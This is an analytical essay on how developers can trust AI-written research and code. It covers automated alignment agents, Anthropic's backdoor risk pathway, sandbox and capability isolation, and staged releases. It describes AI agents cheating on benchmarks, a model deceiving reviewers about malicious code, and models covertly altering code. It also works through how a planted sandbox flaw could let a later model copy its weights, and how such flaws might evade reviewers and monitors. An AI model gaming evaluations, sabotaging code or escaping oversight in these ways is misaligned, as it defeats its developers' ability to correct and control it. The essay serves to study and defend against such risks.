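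### Ten alignment failures that benchmarks can measure

Agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better when they had a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave them ten common ways in which a language model can misbehave, such as stating something it knows to be false, agreeing with a user's mistakes, or obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, the agents looked for a training method that would reduce it in a small model. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

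1. The agent read what the others had tried, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
2. An AI monitor read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the answers of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. It disqualified the method if the model had become measurably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

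The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a method raises a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 80%, it closes half of the gap to 100% and scores 0.5. The program combines the benchmark scores by multiplying them together and taking a root (the geometric mean), so a method that scores 0.5 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third gets 0 overall. This discourages agents from improving one measure and neglecting the others.

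The best score among many methods tends to overstate how good that method is, because the score is usually partly luck. Each run scored roughly 150 methods. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore also used a benchmark that the agents never saw, where the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. They also ran audits in which an AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The chosen methods reduced the failure in almost all of these audits and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

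Programs and AI systems did the judging, using measures that people had chosen in advance. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method for the same benchmarks. They proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas as the agents could, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

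A monitor that read the records afterwards identified 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor might miss agents that tried harder.

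The comparison with the two rejected papers isn't controlled, since the tasks, tools and judges all differed. Expert reviewers might have rejected the ten methods too, for lack of originality, if they had graded them as conference papers. Of the agents' methods for reducing the tendency to agree with users, 98% built on the same published idea. But a developer who wants a more honest model can use a method that works even if it isn't original.

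A finding of this kind can affect a commercial model quickly. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The audit can't detect other problems that the new training may have caused.

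### Alignment research that rests on argument

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished empirical research, which people can evaluate largely by experiment, from conceptual research, which depends mainly on argument. Empirical research is easiest to judge when success is measured by a number, as it was for the ten failures. When it isn't, scientists can still use established practices such as replication and expert criticism. People have far fewer ways to check conceptual research, and Carlsmith thought it would be considerably harder to automate safely.

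Suppose an AI system writes a 50-page argument that the next model will remain honest even when it has a real chance to take control of its developer's computers. Experimenters can simulate that situation, but the next model may behave well only because it recognises the simulation. Giving the model a real chance could be disastrous. The developer therefore has to judge whether good behaviour in the tests is enough reason to expect it elsewhere. Experts have no agreed way to settle such questions, and Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagreed about closely related ones after years of discussion.

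Carlsmith suggested that people can also evaluate the process that produced an argument. They could test how well the same system reasons about questions with known answers, or examine its internal workings for signs of deception. This gives people evidence for trusting the system, but it may reason well where they can check the answer and badly, or dishonestly, where they can't. Carlsmith also hoped that AI systems would do the empirical research first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research, including methods of scalable oversight.

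Honest AI systems could also produce harmful research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine work that looks convincing but contains critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. They set aside deliberate sabotage, which Anthropic counts among the risks it assesses for its own models, and cases in which researchers know they have failed to find a solution. They expect the unnoticed errors to be systematic. If 20 people with different backgrounds each wrote an argument about the next model, a mistake in one would probably conflict with something in the other 19. Twenty arguments from copies of one AI system could all contain the same mistake, and their agreement would make it more convincing. The developer would then train the next model in the false belief that it was safe, and might put that model in charge of the research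 on its successor.

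## AI-written code inside an AI developer

Code can affect the next model more directly than a false research finding, which has an effect only if people believe it and act on it. AI developers now have their models write much of the software that trains, tests and confines later ones. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Outsiders can't check this figure, and it doesn't distinguish important code from trivial code. But Anthropic also says it uses its models for research, training, security and safeguards.

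Inside an AI developer, an agent may write the code for a sandbox. It may also write training software, which determines what the next model learns, or security settings, which determine who can copy that model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). By contrast, a refund function that an agent writes for a payment service can move money, but it can't change the virtual machine in which the agent writes the next function.

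Suppose a model writes the network settings for the sandbox that will hold its successor. The settings should allow only addresses that end in `.example.com`, but the model leaves out the first dot. The sandbox then also allows `notexample.com`, which anyone could register. The flaw causes no trouble while well-behaved models use the sandbox, so nobody has a reason to look for it. A later model could use it to send files to an accomplice who had registered that address. Unlike the backdoor that Thompson's compiler passed on automatically, this flaw does harm only if a later model finds and uses it.

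### What a backdoor for later models would have to achieve

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company used heavily for its own coding but released only to selected customers. The report sets out six pathways by which the model's actions inside Anthropic could lead to serious harm later. In the third, "Code backdoors to help future misaligned models", the model plants a vulnerability that does no damage by itself but makes Anthropic's systems easier for a later model to compromise. The later model might then copy its own weights to an outside server, or run on Anthropic's machines without supervision.

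According to Anthropic, a flaw that mattered would have to meet these conditions:

1. It gives the later model a very large advantage over what it could get from vulnerabilities that are already there.
2. The later model can find it much more easily than Anthropic can.
3. This is true even if the later model isn't far more capable than people.

The third condition is there because a vastly more capable model could find plenty of other ways in and would gain little from a planted one. The backdoor is most useful to a successor whose abilities are close to those of the people reviewing the code. Such a successor would need some other advantage to find what they missed. Training similar to the author's might give it one, because it might look in the places where the author would hide something. But a copy of the author could search those places for the reviewers today, if it was willing to report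 what it found.

The first condition implies that a successful backdoor becomes more valuable as Anthropic fixes ordinary vulnerabilities, even though those fixes make the company safer overall. Suppose a later model would have a 90% chance of breaking out through accidental vulnerabilities. A planted flaw that always works would add only 10 percentage points. If Anthropic improved its security until that chance was 5%, the same flaw would add 95 points.

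Anthropic concludes that a model would probably need significant strategic thinking, many attempts, or both. It would also need considerable skill to avoid raising an alarm.

### Three factors, each rated "moderate"

Anthropic names three factors that reduce the risk from this pathway and rates the protection each provides as "moderate". The other five pathways all have at least one factor rated "weak", so by the company's ratings this pathway is one of the better defended.

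- *Likely lack of propensity*: the model probably wouldn't try.
- *Monitoring and related safeguards*: employees may notice something odd as they work with the model, automated monitors read records of its work, and both people and AI systems review proposed changes to the code.
- *Other security infrastructure*: standard tools restrict and monitor network traffic, both to the internet and between groups of machines.

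These correspond closely to the safeguards that remain for any artifact after release: trusting its author, judging it and limiting its authority.

Some of the checks in the second group apply to the code itself. The AI reviewer looks for common errors, obvious vulnerabilities, and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. Anthropic also runs automatic tests of fixed security rules. For example, if two machines should never exchange traffic, a test confirms that they can't. Such a test works equally well against mistakes and sabotage, whoever wrote the code. It would catch the missing dot if somebody had thought to include an address like `notexample.com`.

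Lack of propensity, by contrast, is a claim about the author. Nobody can confirm it by reading the code. Anthropic's argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. A model with persistent harmful goals would have to hide them throughout testing and a period of trial use inside the company.
2. In tests, Mythos Preview wasn't good enough at keeping secrets to do this reliably.
3. Anthropic found no sign of such goals, even when it gave the model simulated opportunities to tamper with important internal code.
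4. The model therefore probably doesn't have them.

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes ignored instructions to get around an obstacle. In fewer than two of every million responses, it was also dishonest about this or tried to make it harder to notice. Anthropic thinks that if the model ever added a vulnerability, it would most likely be a side effect of such a workaround. The company has no evidence that the model would make the vulnerability hard for reviewers to find.

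The argument gives some reason to accept the code, but much less than checking it would. It applies only to bad intentions, and Anthropic's April assessment explicitly excludes honest mistakes, although Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. A misaligned successor could use an accidental hole in its sandbox just as easily as a deliberate one.

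Evidence about the model that wrote the code can also go out of date. Anthropic warns that its conclusions don't automatically extend to similar later models, because alignment is very sensitive to the details of training, so it expects to repeat the analysis for new models. But code stays in use after the model that wrote it has been replaced. If Anthropic later learned that Mythos Preview was less trustworthy than it had seemed, it would lose one of its reasons for accepting the code the model wrote in April.

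Developers also can't assume that capable models never tamper with code. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulated high-stakes situations in which frontier models, acting as agents, covertly changed code. They present these as case studies of failures, so the results don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary work.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's series of assessments began with a trial version by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The most recent is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The wording of the overall rating has changed as follows:

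| Published | Main models covered | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |

When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explained that the August rating reflected greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

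The backdoor pathway is still third on the list, which now has eight entries. The two new entries cover the use of Claude by other AI developers and by governments. In April, Anthropic left out risks from external use because few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's argument has changed more than its list of pathways. In April, it rated separate factors for each pathway. In August, it relied mostly on eight general claims and assessed the pathways one by one in only about two pages. The most important claim, according to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably couldn't undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Many of the other claims depend on this one because they treat a lack of evidence of harmful goals as a sign that the models don't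 have them.

Finding no signs of harmful goals in a model is stronger evidence that it has none if a model with such goals would be likely to show them. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful goals. Finding no signs lowers that chance to about 0.6% if such a model would show signs 95% of the time, but only to about 8% if it would show them 20% of the time.

For backdoors, the incidents mainly weaken the claim about the author. The most relevant is the one at AISI, where Mythos 5 invented people to argue for its malicious contribution. In April, Anthropic had said that a model might help get a backdoor through review by giving engineers innocent explanations for suspicious code. The AISI incident is evidence that a Claude model will sometimes submit harmful code and deceive the person who has to judge it. But the agent was trying to complete a hacking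 exercise, not to help a later model, so its behavior isn't evidence of the long-term aim that this pathway requires. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the records of that incident when it published the August report.

The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, leaving aside deliberately engineered misalignment, Anthropic's first six claims would still put the risk from the eight pathways at "very low". He says Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. He adds that the eighth claim rates deliberately engineered misalignment as a "low" risk, which rules out a lower overall rating anyway, but he agrees that the uncertainty alone would justify "low". The change therefore reflects less confidence in the overall case, not a discovery about backdoors in particular.

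In October 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement for a planned sale of shares, in which it warns investors that misaligned behaviour during internal use could introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems or into the training of future models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Companies list many unlikely risks in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely this is.

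### METR's reviews

METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The report already included the backdoor pathway. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

METR was less satisfied with the reasoning, and considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly disagreed about how well Anthropic's alignment assessment could detect bad behaviour, since the model might have recognised that it was in a test and behaved better as a result. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended investigating more deeply whether the model recognises tests and whether it can disguise misaligned reasoning.

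METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about many dangers, but weaker evidence about backdoors, because a flaw meant for a later model would cause no incident until that model existed.

An absence of known incidents can also be misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the January 2026 incident its July search missed involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered the incident only in August, months after METR's review. It happened during a test rather than in public use, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote, but METR might have been more cautious if it had known.

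Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2. If such a model writes code inside the company, outsiders can't compare the company's account of the model with their own experience.

METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

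### Whether catching a few attempts is enough

Anthropic argued in April that catching a relatively low percentage of attempts would probably prevent significant harm from backdoors. Its reasoning, given for a similar pathway, is that one discovery would lead staff to search for similar attempts and deal with most of them. In August it divided the argument into steps: a model that tried to do harm would probably try several times, several of those attempts would be visible to monitors, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it would then limit the damage.

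Suppose Anthropic has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. Each attempt then has a 90% chance of passing, so the chance that 20 attempts all pass is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The table gives the chance that every attempt passes for three detection rates.

| Chance of catching each attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
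| 10% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 1 in a million |

So even poor detection protects well against a model that has to try many times, but offers very little protection against one that needs to succeed only once. The argument depends on which kind of model Anthropic has.

Anthropic offers a statistical reason to expect more than one attempt. Many copies of a model work separately, and if each decides for itself whether to attack, they can't arrange for exactly one of them to do so. With *n* good opportunities, their best chance of exactly one attack comes from attacking each time with probability 1/*n*. The chance is then (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1), which is 44% for three opportunities and approaches 37% as the number grows. In the other 63% of cases, the copies either never attack or attack at least twice. (Anthropic's footnote leaves a "1 −" out of the formula, but the 63% is right.)

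This result is weaker than it may seem, because the 63% includes the 37% of cases in which no copy attacks. Two or more attacks occur only 26% of the time. Among the cases with any attack, 58% have exactly one. That figure rises to 95% if the copies average only 0.1 attacks over all their opportunities, and falls to about 3% if they average five. Anthropic's conclusion that a model which attacks once would probably attack again therefore doesn't follow from the calculation without the further assumption that the model attacks fairly often.

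A reluctant model is less dangerous overall because it usually never attacks. But when it does, the argument from repeated attempts is weakest. Anthropic's better argument is that a single flaw would rarely help a later model enough to matter, so a model without great strategic skill would have to plant several.

The 12% figure also assumes that catching one attempt is independent of catching another. Suppose instead that reviewers always recognise one of ten types of flaw and never recognise the other nine. If a model picks a type at random and uses it 20 times, there is a 90% chance that all 20 attempts pass, the same as for a single attempt. Copies of a model probably do favour similar tricks, but the similarity would help Anthropic after a discovery because staff would know what to search for.

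Copies might also learn from one another which tricks work. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to get far without being noticed, because the copies would have to communicate through text that monitors or employees read. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* mostly agrees with Anthropic's assessment of how misalignment might spread between copies, but finds the analysis somewhat ad hoc.

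A reviewer who mistakes a planted flaw for an ordinary error may correct it and move on without starting a search. Suppose reviewers catch 10% of planted flaws but recognise only half of those as possible sabotage. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of starting a search, and the chance that 20 attempts all avoid one is about 36%. thezvi raises a related doubt about the August argument. Anthropic already detects and tolerates some kinds of misbehaviour, so evidence of more serious misbehaviour would have to stand out from it.

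After catching one flaw, Anthropic would also have to find the ones it had missed. At a 10% detection rate, a model that kept trying would on average be caught on its tenth attempt, with nine flaws already in the code. Staff could look first for flaws similar to the one they had found, but if they no longer trusted the model at all, they would have to review everything it had written. If a company merges a million lines a month and one model writes 80% of them, that model produces 4.8 million lines in six months. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would take one person 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work.

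## Limiting what finished software may do

If it's impractical to read everything an AI system has written, people can still limit what the code can do. A released program normally has the same permissions as whoever runs it, but a company can apply least privilege to it too, granting only the permissions it needs, and enforce those limits for as long as the program is in use. If the permissions are tight enough, a flaw does little damage, and nobody has to judge the program's quality before release.

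Limiting what finished software may do is probably the best alternative to judging every artifact. It can work very well for software, but it can't help with research findings, which have no permissions to restrict. One of the most demanding tests took place on a military helicopter.

### Dividing up a helicopter's software

Between 2012 and 2017, the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Researchers rebuilt parts of the software in several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A red team, a group hired to find security weaknesses, tried to break into each vehicle before and after the changes.

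The red team easily defeated the original software on both aircraft. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator and fly it themselves, according to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). They needed less than an hour to take over the helicopter, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues), and could then have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

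The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer keeps it in the air, while the mission computer communicates with the ground and runs the camera. The mission computer's software was a single program of 87,000 lines running on Linux, so someone who took over the camera code was already inside the program that passed orders to the flight computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the developers of a small operating-system kernel called seL4, gives a simplified account of how Boeing's engineers divided it up:

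1. They ran the whole program, unchanged, in a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself but made the next steps possible.
2. They split the program into several virtual machines and allowed only the communication that each one needed.
3. They rewrote the most important parts, such as the code that checks orders from the ground, as small separate programs. The camera software stayed in a virtual machine with ordinary Linux, and they assumed that attackers could take it over.
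4. They worked out the worst that an attacker could do from each part.

### How seL4 keeps the parts separate

A program running on seL4 can affect something outside itself only if it holds a *capability*, which combines a reference to an object with the right to use it in certain ways. The kernel stores the capabilities, so a program can't forge one. The camera software might have a capability to send messages to the mission manager, the program that directs the flight plan, but none for the flight computer. It then can't address the flight computer, however badly it behaves. This approach is called *capability-based security*.

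seL4's developers proved that no component can ever gain more authority than the system's written policy gives it, and that no component can change data the policy doesn't let it change. A further proof covers reading other components' data. On one family of processors, the proofs extend from the kernel's 10,000 lines of C to the executable, so users don't have to trust the compiler that built it. An attack like Thompson's would therefore not get past them.

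A running system of this kind has tens of thousands of objects and capabilities, and one wrong setting could create a security hole. Engineers therefore draw a diagram of the components and their connections, and a tool called CAmkES generates the settings from it, along with a proof that they match the diagram. Much of the method's appeal for AI-written code is that a reviewer has to understand a diagram with perhaps ten boxes but doesn't have to read the code inside the untrusted ones.

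### What the red team could and couldn't do

The red team had six weeks for each assessment and full access to the source code and design documents. In the second phase they also got administrator rights inside the Linux virtual machine, so they could run any code there. This put them in the position of a hostile author whose code had passed every review.

Fisher and colleagues report that the red team could not get out of the virtual machine or disrupt the vehicles' operation from inside it. In one test, the red team attacked the quadcopter from on board while it was flying and destroyed the camera application, but everything the quadcopter needed for flight kept working.

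The helicopter test followed in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board who never touched the controls. DARPA (2025) mentions two test pilots. One attack came from an infected USB device plugged in during maintenance. In the other, rogue camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Neither attack affected the safety of the flight.

The camera attack closely resembles a backdoor in AI-written code, because the harmful software was already in the finished product when the helicopter took off. That software could do no more than send false data to the mission manager, which checks such data before using it.

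### What the experiment leaves open

Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, praises the security of the rebuilt vehicles but says vulnerabilities remained. Cofer and colleagues, who did the rebuilding, write that the red team found nothing exploitable in the parts they had rebuilt. Both accounts agree that the separation between components held. They seem to disagree mostly about whether a wrong specification counts as a vulnerability.

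Some of the specifications were wrong. In one test, software meant to keep an aircraft inside a set area failed because its specification didn't capture what the designers wanted. The red team also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its software used a poor model of how quickly the vehicle could slow down. Draper Laboratory adds that engineers without special training sometimes believed a tool guaranteed more than it did.

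The programme also excluded many kinds of attack from its scope. Researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers couldn't touch it, and nobody can stop an enemy from jamming a radio. seL4's proofs don't cover timing, so two components might still exchange information through changes in the machine's speed, as Lampson's programs could.

The most important limit is that seL4 couldn't protect the helicopter from errors in its own flight software, because software that is allowed to steer can also steer badly. It only protected the flight software from the camera software. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft, because they thought it a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate user might need. If an AI system had written the flight controller and made an error in it, seL4 would not have blocked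 the faulty commands, since they would have used permitted channels. seL4's developers acknowledge that their method gives diminishing returns when safety depends on too many trusted components, or on very large ones.

### The confused deputy

Someone can also trick a program into using its legitimate authority to do harm. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company gave its compiler permission to write in the compiler's own directory, where it recorded statistics in a file. Users could also tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

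A program led to misuse its authority in this way is called a *confused deputy*. The compiler had some authority from the user and some from the company, and no way to specify which to use. Hardy points out that the code for saving debugging information was correct when it was written. It became wrong when the compiler was given an extra permission, so someone reviewing the code alone would have found no mistake.

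Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to switch between its two sources of authority, but other programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a system in which the user gives the compiler a capability to the output file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing records has no capability for them to pass on, so the trick fails and no extra check is needed.

The web shop whose customers could read one another's invoices had the same problem. The page had permission to read every invoice and used that permission for anyone who typed in an invoice number. If the login system had given the page a capability that covered only the current customer's invoices, the error would still be in the code, but changing the number would not reveal anyone else's invoice. Restricting authority can thus make a common accidental flaw harmless before anyone finds it.

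AI agents easily become confused deputies, because they read instructions and data as the same kind of text. When a malicious file led Claude Cowork to upload a user's documents, Claude had the user's permission to read them but sent them where the attacker wanted. Some recent standards address part of this problem. One is the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to outside tools. According to the AI company TinyFish, its June 2025 authorisation rules include access tokens that only the intended service will accept, and permissions limited to the task. A badly written tool that receives such a token can't use it on a different service.

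Capabilities don't stop someone from tricking a program into misusing authority it properly holds. For example, a fraudster might send a company a fake invoice that looks like a regular supplier's but has a new account number. The payment program has a valid capability to pay suppliers, so it could pay the fraudster.

### An image viewer and a payment router

Restricting a program's permissions gives more protection when the program needs few of them. An image viewer only needs to read the picture that the user opens and draw it in a window. On most computers it can also read the user's other files and connect to the internet, because the user can. If the operating system takes those permissions away, a backdoor in the viewer can't steal anything, because it can't read the other files or send data out. The viewer could still crash or use too much memory, but the operating system can limit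 the memory.

An image viewer with limited permissions can still show the wrong picture. This hardly matters for holiday photographs, but if a hospital uses the viewer for X-rays and it swaps left and right, a surgeon may operate on the wrong side. The viewer has the same permissions in both cases, and the harm occurs because the surgeon relies on what it displays.

A payment router selects the bank that will carry out each payment a customer orders. Suppose a company's router handles 50,000 payments a day averaging $200, or $10 million a day. The company blocks single payments above $5,000 and stops the router for the day once it has sent $12 million. These limits would prevent a flaw from emptying the company's accounts at once. But if the router sends 1% of the payments to the wrong people, the company loses $100,000 a day without reaching either limit.

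The company can do better by putting a small checking program between the router and the banks. The checker compares each payment with the customer's signed order and lets it through only if the recipient and amount match and the order is still unpaid. This would stop misdirected and double payments, including those made by the refund function. The checker might be a few hundred lines long, so people could read it carefully or even prove it correct. They could then treat the router as Boeing treated the camera software.

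The router would still choose the bank. If one bank charges 10 cents a payment and another charges 30, a router that always picks the expensive one costs the company an extra $10,000 a day, even though every payment passes the check. The company could have the checker confirm that each payment goes through the cheapest available bank. But the checker would then need data on every bank's fees, opening hours and current delays, and would soon be as complicated as the router.

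Each rule the company adds to the checker also specifies part of what the router should do. When the rules cover everything that matters, the company is judging the router's output one payment at a time, after release instead of before. The rules can also be wrong, as was the specification that let an aircraft leave its area.

### What separation costs

Separating programs slows them down a little. Fisher and colleagues report that sending a message between components takes 227 processor cycles on seL4, about 10% more than the 206 it takes on a similar kernel without proofs. The safety pilot noticed no change in how the helicopter handled.

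The developers of the seL4 kernel spent about two person-years designing and building it and another 11 proving it correct, in a proof of roughly 480,000 lines. But anyone can use the finished kernel, so each new project only has to divide up its own software and decide what each part may do. The developers say that people can now build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

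These figures come from software that people wrote. AI-written code doesn't change the overhead of a message between components, but agents could reduce the work of dividing the software by proposing the diagram and rewriting the parts. The diagram would then be AI-written too, and somebody would have to review it because the whole arrangement would depend on it, although ten boxes are much easier to review than 87,000 lines.

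### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

When a program needs broad authority, a company can still limit how many machines a flaw reaches. In a *staged release*, the company sends a new version to a small group of machines first and continues only if nothing goes wrong. In a *rollback*, it replaces the new version with the old one. CrowdStrike, the security company that tested DeepSeek's code, released an update without staging it on 19 July 2024, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that these were less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*).

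CrowdStrike's Falcon program looks for attacks on a computer. It includes a driver that runs inside the Windows kernel, where an error can bring down the whole machine. To keep up with new attacks, CrowdStrike regularly sends out files of detection rules, which the company regards as data and not as code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused the crash:

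1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new kind of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values for them.
2. In tests and in the first real rules, the last field said to accept anything, so the program never looked for the missing value.
3. On 19 July a new rule asked for something specific in the last field. An automatic checker approved the rule because it also assumed that there would be 21 values.
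4. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

Microsoft had certified that version of Falcon with the rule files that existed at the time. A later file made the certified program do something nobody had tested.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. This protected computers that hadn't yet received the file, but Tom's Guide noted that it couldn't help those that had already crashed. They crashed again at every restart, so they couldn't download a correction. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that staff had to go to each machine unless their company found a way to automate the repair. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2 million hours. Ten days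 later, around 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online again.

CrowdStrike now sends each new set of rules to a test group and then to successively larger groups, called rings. It checks for problems before each step and rolls back the rules if it finds any. Customers can also choose when and where they receive new rules. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of about 8.5 million.

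In November 2024, Microsoft also announced a way to repair Windows computers remotely even when they can't start (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft requires its security partners to release updates gradually and monitor the effects (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). It plans to move security products out of the kernel, which would apply least privilege to software after release. If Falcon had read its rules outside the kernel, the same error would probably have crashed Falcon and left Windows running. CrowdStrike supports the move but says a robust security product still needs a kernel driver for some of its work.

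### Flaws that get through a staged release

A staged release works best against flaws that show themselves quickly and often. Suppose a company sends an update to 10,000 machines for one day and then to 10 million:

| Machines affected each day | Chance that the first group reveals the flaw | Machines affected each day after full release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
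| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 |

The table is based on the assumption that somebody notices every failure. People notice a crash, but not necessarily a refund paid twice. Keeping the update in the first group for longer would reveal rarer flaws, but everyone else would wait longer for it. The delay matters for a security update, since attackers may already be using the weakness it fixes.

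A dormant flaw can pass through every stage of a release. CrowdStrike's mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values had no effect for five months, through tests and several successful releases of new rules. Releasing in rings would have caught the rule that triggered the mismatch in July, but not the mismatch itself in February. A saboteur could deliberately create a dormant flaw by setting it to activate six months later, long after the release had reached everyone.

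Freund caught the xz Utils backdoor in a pre-release edition of Linux, which works rather like the first ring of a staged rollout. He noticed it only because it slowed his logins. If the backdoor had done nothing until somebody used it, it might well have reached the stable editions.

Rollback also becomes harder the longer a flaw stays hidden. If the flaw entered the software a year ago, every version since has it. Going back to a clean version means losing a year of fixes, including fixes for other security flaws, and the old version may not be able to read data that newer versions saved.

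Even a quick rollback restores only the software. It can't retrieve a customer list that somebody has copied, and the company can recover a mistaken payment only if the recipient or the bank cooperates. A company can sometimes gain time by delaying what the software does. For example, the payment router could hold every payment for an hour. Customers would have to wait, and the delay would help only if staff noticed a problem in time to cancel the held payments.

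Some dormant flaws can cause irreversible harm. The missing dot in a sandbox's network settings does nothing until a later model finds it. If that model then copies its weights to an outside server, its developer can correct the settings within minutes, but that won't remove the copy.
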